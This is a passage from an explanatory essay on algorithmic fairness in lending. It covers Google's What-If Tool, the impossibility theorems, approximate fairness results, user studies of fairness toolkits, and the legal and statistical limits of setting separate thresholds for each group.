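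|---|---|---|
| Group unaware and group thresholds | The same threshold for all, if scores are calibrated | 0.5 for both groups |
| Demographic parity and equal opportunity | Approve everyone or no one, and sometimes isolated points between | Only everyone or no one |
| Demographic parity and equal accuracy | At least one pair, if scores are finely graded | None |
| Equal opportunity and equal accuracy | At least one pair, if scores are finely graded | None |
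| Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal accuracy | Only pairs with a true positive rate of 50%, if any | None |

A user would have trouble discovering these limits by pressing the tool's buttons. The demographic parity button displays only the lowest-cost set of thresholds it finds, so a set that also satisfies another criterion could exist without being shown. The user also can't tell whether a conflict is specific to this model, so that a better model might remove it, or mathematically unavoidable for every model. The theorems answer that question for the combinations of criteria they cover, but the paper by Wexler and colleagues cites neither theorem, and Weinberger's essay names neither. The paper does warn that demographic parity can disadvantage groups with lower true positive rates, as happens to group A in the loan example when the bank approves 20% of each group.

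### When nearly equal is good enough

Both theorems concern exact equality, which few lenders or regulators would insist on. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the data must approach equal base rates or perfect prediction as the permitted differences shrink towards zero. If differences of several percentage points are allowed, there is considerable room to meet the criteria together even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

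In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) divided the possible rates into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that equalise precision, the false positive rate and the false negative rate between two groups to within a set tolerance. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. The totals depend on the size of the steps, but the number of combinations grows quickly as the tolerance increases. At a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained for base rates up to 20 points apart.

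Those gaps include the one in the COMPAS data. With the COMPAS base rates, the identity allows precision of 63.5% for Black defendants and 58.5% for white defendants, true positive rates of 37.5% and 42.5%, and false positive rates of about 23% and 20%. The two groups then differ by 5 percentage points or less on each measure, though a real score may not be able to achieve these rates.

Bell and colleagues next used five real datasets with 16 prediction tasks. For each task, they used an optimisation program to search for a set of people to select that would keep all three measures within tolerance, with precision capped at 70%. They repeated the search for different numbers of people selected, since a bank, for example, may have a limited number of loans to give. The results varied widely.

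| Task | Groups and base rates | Shares of people selected that allowed a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default, Taiwan | Women 21%, men 24% | All |
| Employment, New York | Four racial groups, 42% to 50% | All |
| Diabetes risk, Bangladesh | Women 90%, men 45% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian exam | Women 4%, men 11% | None |
| German exam, Ukraine | Rural 27%, urban 9% | None |

The Ukrainian exam had no solution even though its base rates differ by only 6 points, while the diabetes task had some despite a gap of 45 points. The identity helps explain this because it depends on the ratio between the groups' values of p/(1 − p), which can be large for rare outcomes even when the gap is small. The ratio is larger still in the diabetes data, but solutions appear there only when the program selects very few people. Both error-related rates in the identity are then close to zero, so they can differ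 by a large factor and still be only a few points apart.

These searches used the recorded outcomes, so they show that a suitable set of people exists, but not that a model could identify them in advance. The program could also select any set of people, whereas the What-If Tool has to select them in order of their scores. The findings are good evidence that the theorems aren't a reason to give up on meeting several criteria at once, but much weaker evidence that a lender could meet them by adjusting thresholds.

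Narrowing the gap between groups also sacrifices less accuracy than closing it. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves that each further equal reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before, for criteria including demographic parity and equal opportunity. It also shows that, if the scores are the true probabilities, the most accurate way to satisfy either of those two criteria is generally to set a separate threshold for each group, as the tool does. When many people share a score, the most accurate rule may have to decide some cases at random, which the tool's thresholds cannot do.

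Changing the data until the base rates match can leave a disparity that the usual measures miss, even though equal base rates are an exception to the theorems. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a warning from Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data in this way. The result appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they used data from audit studies. The paper reports gaps in both demographic parity and equalized odds for each of its eight domains, because a single measure can hide the trade-off.

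*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria comparing two groups, however long, can certify that a model is fair. Even a model that satisfied all five of the tool's criteria could still treat the groups differently in a way that those criteria don't measure.

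## Fairness as a trade-off to try out: the case and the objections

A lender often can't satisfy every fairness criterion, so someone has to choose among them. In his essay, Weinberger argues that people should make this choice after trying out the options and seeing the trade-offs.

### The argument, step by step

Weinberger doesn't present a formal argument, but his essay contains one with four premises and a conclusion:

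1. People often disagree about which kind of fairness applies.
2. Every kind requires technical and non-technical decisions, with trade-offs that can be "wrenching".
3. No single kind is the right answer.
4. Humans, not computers, should choose.
5. A tool that lets people try each kind and see the trade-offs therefore helps them make the decision.

The first premise is easy to accept. Harvard Business Review's *How Machine Learning Pushes Us to Define Fairness* (2019) adds that people agree far more easily about what is unfair than about what is fair. For example, Americans who agree that racial discrimination is unfair still argue about whether affirmative action is a fair remedy.

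The second premise is also reasonable, but the tool doesn't show every trade-off in the essay. The first expert says that approving a less qualified woman means refusing a qualified man, because the lender can make only a limited number of loans. The tool doesn't limit the number of loans when it searches for thresholds. In the two-group loan example, the bank first approves 70 people, and demographic parity changes this to 40 or 100, depending on the cost ratio. A lender with money for exactly 70 loans would face the expert's trade-off, but the tool wouldn't show it.

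Disagreement alone doesn't establish the third premise, since one side may be wrong. Weinberger's experts end the night finding situations that suit each kind of fairness, which suggests that the right answer depends on the situation. Mortgages could still have a right answer, and the lender would need reasons as well as a display of results to find it.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that people who see the trade-offs will choose better. Weinberger came close to defending it on Joho the Blog. He wrote that fairness had worked as a moral idea because it was vague enough for intuition to guide people, and that machine learning would force them to be specific. He expected "a big mess", after which "we'll be better at being fair". This prediction is about how people behave, so studies of users could test it.

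The tool's makers made limited claims for it. Wexler called the smile-detection demonstration only a starting point and hoped that people would use the tool "to begin assessing fairness". In its census walkthrough, Google PAIR warns that there is "no silver bullet" and mentions adding training data and building fairness into the training process as alternatives to moving thresholds. It also asks whether a model that accurately reflects an unequal world should perpetuate that inequality, but leaves the question for discussion outside the tool.

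### What the Boston students could conclude

Wexler and colleagues report only one fairness case, the MIT students' model of Boston police stops, which predicts whether an officer would search or frisk someone. The students compared racial groups at one shared threshold, then applied the tool's fairness strategies to see how the thresholds and results changed. In their equal opportunity analysis, they ranked white people as the most advantaged group and Asian people as the least.

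Because the ground truth is the officers' own decisions, the true positive rate measures how well the model copies the police, not how fairly they behave. Suppose officers stop 100 people in each of two groups. In the first group they frisk 40 people, only 10 of them with good reason. In the second they frisk 10, all with good reason. A model that copies every decision has a true positive rate and an accuracy of 100% in both groups. It therefore satisfies equal opportunity and equal accuracy, even though officers frisked 30 people in the first group without good reason.

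Demographic parity fails in this example, at 40% against 10%, but it would fail by the same amount if all 40 frisks had been justified. The students would have needed other evidence, such as whether each search turned up a weapon, to tell the two situations apart. Wexler and colleagues mention no such evidence among the inputs. The records also cover only people whom officers had already stopped, so the analysis could not detect bias in the stops. The students' ranking of racial groups describes their model and is weak evidence about which groups the police treated unfairly.

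The students also found that changing only the officer often flipped the prediction, which is a stronger result. Officers may differ in how readily they frisk people, although some may have assignments that bring them into situations the records don't describe. The students had not planned to study officers much, so their work shows that playing with a model can lead to discoveries. But they made this one by comparing individual cases, not by choosing between definitions of fairness.

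### How people use fairness toolkits

Researchers have also studied how people use fairness toolkits, software packages for measuring or reducing differences between groups, but few of these studies cover the What-If Tool.

*FairSight* (2019) reports a test with 20 participants, mostly graduate students who knew some machine learning. Each used the What-If Tool and FairSight, a rival program built by the researchers who ran the test, to identify good borrowers in German credit data while protecting women from discrimination. On nine questions that both programs could answer, participants were right 80% of the time with the What-If Tool and 95% with FairSight. An answer counted as right if the participant pointed to the relevant information on the screen.

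The comparison may favor FairSight because its designers chose the questions. The 80% figure is still decent evidence that people with some training can read the What-If Tool's displays after a short tutorial. But it is little evidence for or against Weinberger's prediction, because the researchers set the fairness goal instead of asking participants to choose one.

Lee and Singh (2021), in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, compared six toolkits, including the What-If Tool, and asked practitioners what they needed. They found a steep learning curve and little guidance on choosing a metric. They also warned that a poorly designed toolkit could create "false confidence in flawed algorithms".

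Other studies tested Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, which people use by writing code. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) studied industry practitioners who thought aloud as they worked. Participants who regarded sex as a sensitive feature tried to reduce bias by removing or ignoring it, although other features can stand in for it.

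For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners about how they would build a model. Some already knew one of two fairness toolkits, and the others described their approach before and after a tutorial. The toolkits made participants more aware of fairness metrics and more likely to use them, but no more likely to consider wider questions about harm, such as whether to build the model at all. Some participants treated fairness as a box to tick. All the participants were unpaid volunteers, and many had joined to learn about algorithmic harms, so less interested developers might reflect even less.

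In *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues studied the code of 20 open-source projects instead of using interviews. Developers typically added fairness measurements early and rarely changed them. They seldom tried to correct the disparities, and the corrections they did add tended not to last. This method would miss someone using the What-If Tool's sliders, because moving a slider leaves no trace in a project's code.

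The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies. Before 2022, few practitioners knew the toolkits, including the What-If Tool, but studies since 2023 show many using toolkits in their daily work. Understanding has lagged behind use, and some people interviewed from 2021 to 2025 wanted to use the toolkits but did not understand the difference between metrics such as disparate impact, which compares selection rates, and equal opportunity.

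Deng and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit, appropriate or not, and used the ones they picked to justify their models. A lender could do the same with the What-If Tool by pressing all five buttons and keeping the result it liked best. The lender could guard against this by agreeing on a criterion, with reasons, before looking at any results. But it would then give up much of what Weinberger values in the tool, which is seeing the trade-offs before deciding.

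Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know much more about how practitioners say they work than about whether any toolkit improves their decisions. Weinberger's prediction remains largely untested, and practitioners' habit of picking convenient metrics counts against it.

### Data, labels and the decision itself

Selbst and colleagues argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that work on fair algorithms often goes wrong by separating a model from the society around it. One mistake they describe is the "solutionism trap", overlooking the possibility that the best solution involves no technology.

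This objection applies to the What-If Tool's buttons. Moving a threshold changes who gets a loan, but it doesn't change the interest rate, fill a gap in someone's work history or correct a misleading record of past defaults. It also doesn't help the lender decide whether to use a score at all.

The *FairSight* case study describes a fairness problem that arises before anyone sets a threshold. An imaginary credit analyst removes sex from the German data, then notices that marital status can stand in for it, because almost all the men are single and most of the women are married or divorced. The What-If Tool's fairness buttons would not reveal this pattern, but a user could spot it by plotting marital status against sex in the Datapoint Editor.

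Weinberger partly anticipates the objection when he writes that "societal context" and "downstream effects" influence fairness beyond what the tool captures. A large gap between groups can also prompt a lender to investigate its cause by other means. But his concession limits his conclusion, because the best option may not be among the five. A lender that compares only those five might never consider changing the loan's terms or having a person review the difficult cases.

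### When equal rates do harm

Equalising the groups' results can also hurt the people it is meant to help, as Corbett-Davies and Goel argued in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). Demographic parity in the two-group loan example shows this. The lowest-cost way to achieve it depends on the cost ratio. Compared with a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the effects on group B are as follows.

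| Cost ratio | Share of each group approved | Effect on group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | 100% | 80 more loans, 76 of them to people who would default |
| 0.12 to 0.67 | 50% | 30 more loans, 27 of them to people who would default |
| 0.67 to 7 | 20% | No change, while group A loses 30 loans |
| Above 7 | 0% | Loses all 20 of its loans |

Whatever the cost ratio, no more than half of the extra loans to group B go to people who would repay. With the profits and losses from the 2016 loan page, the bank would lose $18,000 on the 30 extra loans in the second row. The borrowers could suffer too. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Where fairness ends* points out that defaulting on a mortgage "can be personally catastrophic", and asks how willing a lender should be to make riskier loans for the sake of gender balance.

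This objection is convincing only if the scores are accurate, as they are in the example. If a model underrates women, a lower threshold for them can give loans to women who are as likely to repay as the men who qualify, and keeping the same threshold for everyone would be the harmful choice. A lender with reliable records can check this by comparing the repayment rates of men and women with similar scores.

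### The price in accuracy

Some evidence suggests that the second premise exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied real public-policy problems in areas such as education, mental health and housing safety. They adjusted who was selected for help so that true positive rates were more equal across groups, and found that they lost almost no accuracy.

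Their result concerns one criterion, close to the tool's equal opportunity, and programmes that can help only a limited number of people. The trade-off may be larger elsewhere. In the loan example, equal opportunity adds no errors because the single threshold already satisfies it, but demographic parity raises errors from 28 to 40 among 200 applicants at a cost ratio of 1.

A lender therefore can't assume that meeting a fairness criterion will add many errors or only a few. It has to measure the effect with its own model and data, which is a good reason to use a program like the What-If Tool. Even when the total number of errors barely changes, the errors may affect different people, so the lender still has a moral decision to make.

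### Separate thresholds and the law

To apply a separate threshold for each group, a lender has to know each applicant's group and decide what to do about anyone who won't say. With a threshold of 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women, an applicant who scores 0.45 gets the loan only if recorded as a woman.

Balayn and colleagues note that giving groups different thresholds amounts to direct discrimination. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 barred employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that screened job applicants with the tool's separate thresholds for men and women could break this rule if a court treated the model's score as a score on such a test. Lenders face a similar risk under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination by sex or race in any part of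 a credit transaction. A man who scored 0.45 could complain that the lender refused him because of his sex.

These laws are a serious obstacle to using separate thresholds in practice, but a much smaller one to using the tool for diagnosis. A lender could set the thresholds on past data, see how far apart they are, and look for the reason. If it found that the model underrated women because of gaps in their work histories, it could train a better model and apply one threshold to everyone. Weinberger's second expert, who wants to adjust the thresholds themselves, doesn't consider the legal problem.

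### Thresholds from small samples

The tool shows the results of its thresholds on the same data it used to choose them, so groups that look equal on the screen may turn out unequal among new applicants.

Wexler and colleagues' census example shows how large this problem can be. Of its 500 records, 161 were women's, and only 18 of these women had high incomes. The true positive rate for women depends only on those 18, so one changed prediction moves it by almost 6 percentage points. If the measured rate were 60%, the 95% margin of error would be about 23 points in either direction. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 370 high-income women, which means records for roughly 3,300 women.

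Some criteria need less data than others. Demographic parity uses the selection rate, which is calculated from all 161 women, so a measured rate of 12% would have a margin of error of only about 5 percentage points. Dividing the data by two features, such as sex and race, shrinks the groups and widens all of these margins.

The lender can address this objection by choosing thresholds with one set of records, loading a second set, entering the same thresholds by hand and checking whether the groups still match. Google PAIR recommends a similar check for a single threshold. However, the check requires enough data for two good samples, which a lender is least likely to have for small minority groups.

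### Who gets to choose

Weinberger says humans should decide what is fair, but this leaves open which humans. In his story, the lender appoints all five experts. They are ethicists, activists and customer advocates, and none is there as an applicant. He also describes the question behind the tool as what "users want to count as fair", and the tool's users are mostly the people who build models.

In one survey that Deng and colleagues discuss in their review, AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while members of the public tended to prioritize safety and privacy. The review also found that companies usually involve users late, after settling a product's main features, and often only through intermediaries such as user researchers. A loan applicant may be even further from the decision, because the user of the lender's software is a loan officer.

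Giving applicants access to the sliders would not be enough. Participants in *I think this is fair* (2025), who had no AI expertise, found it hard to understand each metric and decide which one fitted their needs. But they could explain why particular metrics matched their concerns, and they understood more when they could pick the kind of explanation that suited them. The researchers used their own program instead of the What-If Tool, and participants rated that program moderately usable.

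Applicants could therefore help choose a criterion if the lender gave them good explanations and agreed to act on their views. They might also want one that isn't on the menu. Wexler and colleagues report that some users asked to add their own fairness constraints through the interface, a feature the team left for future work.
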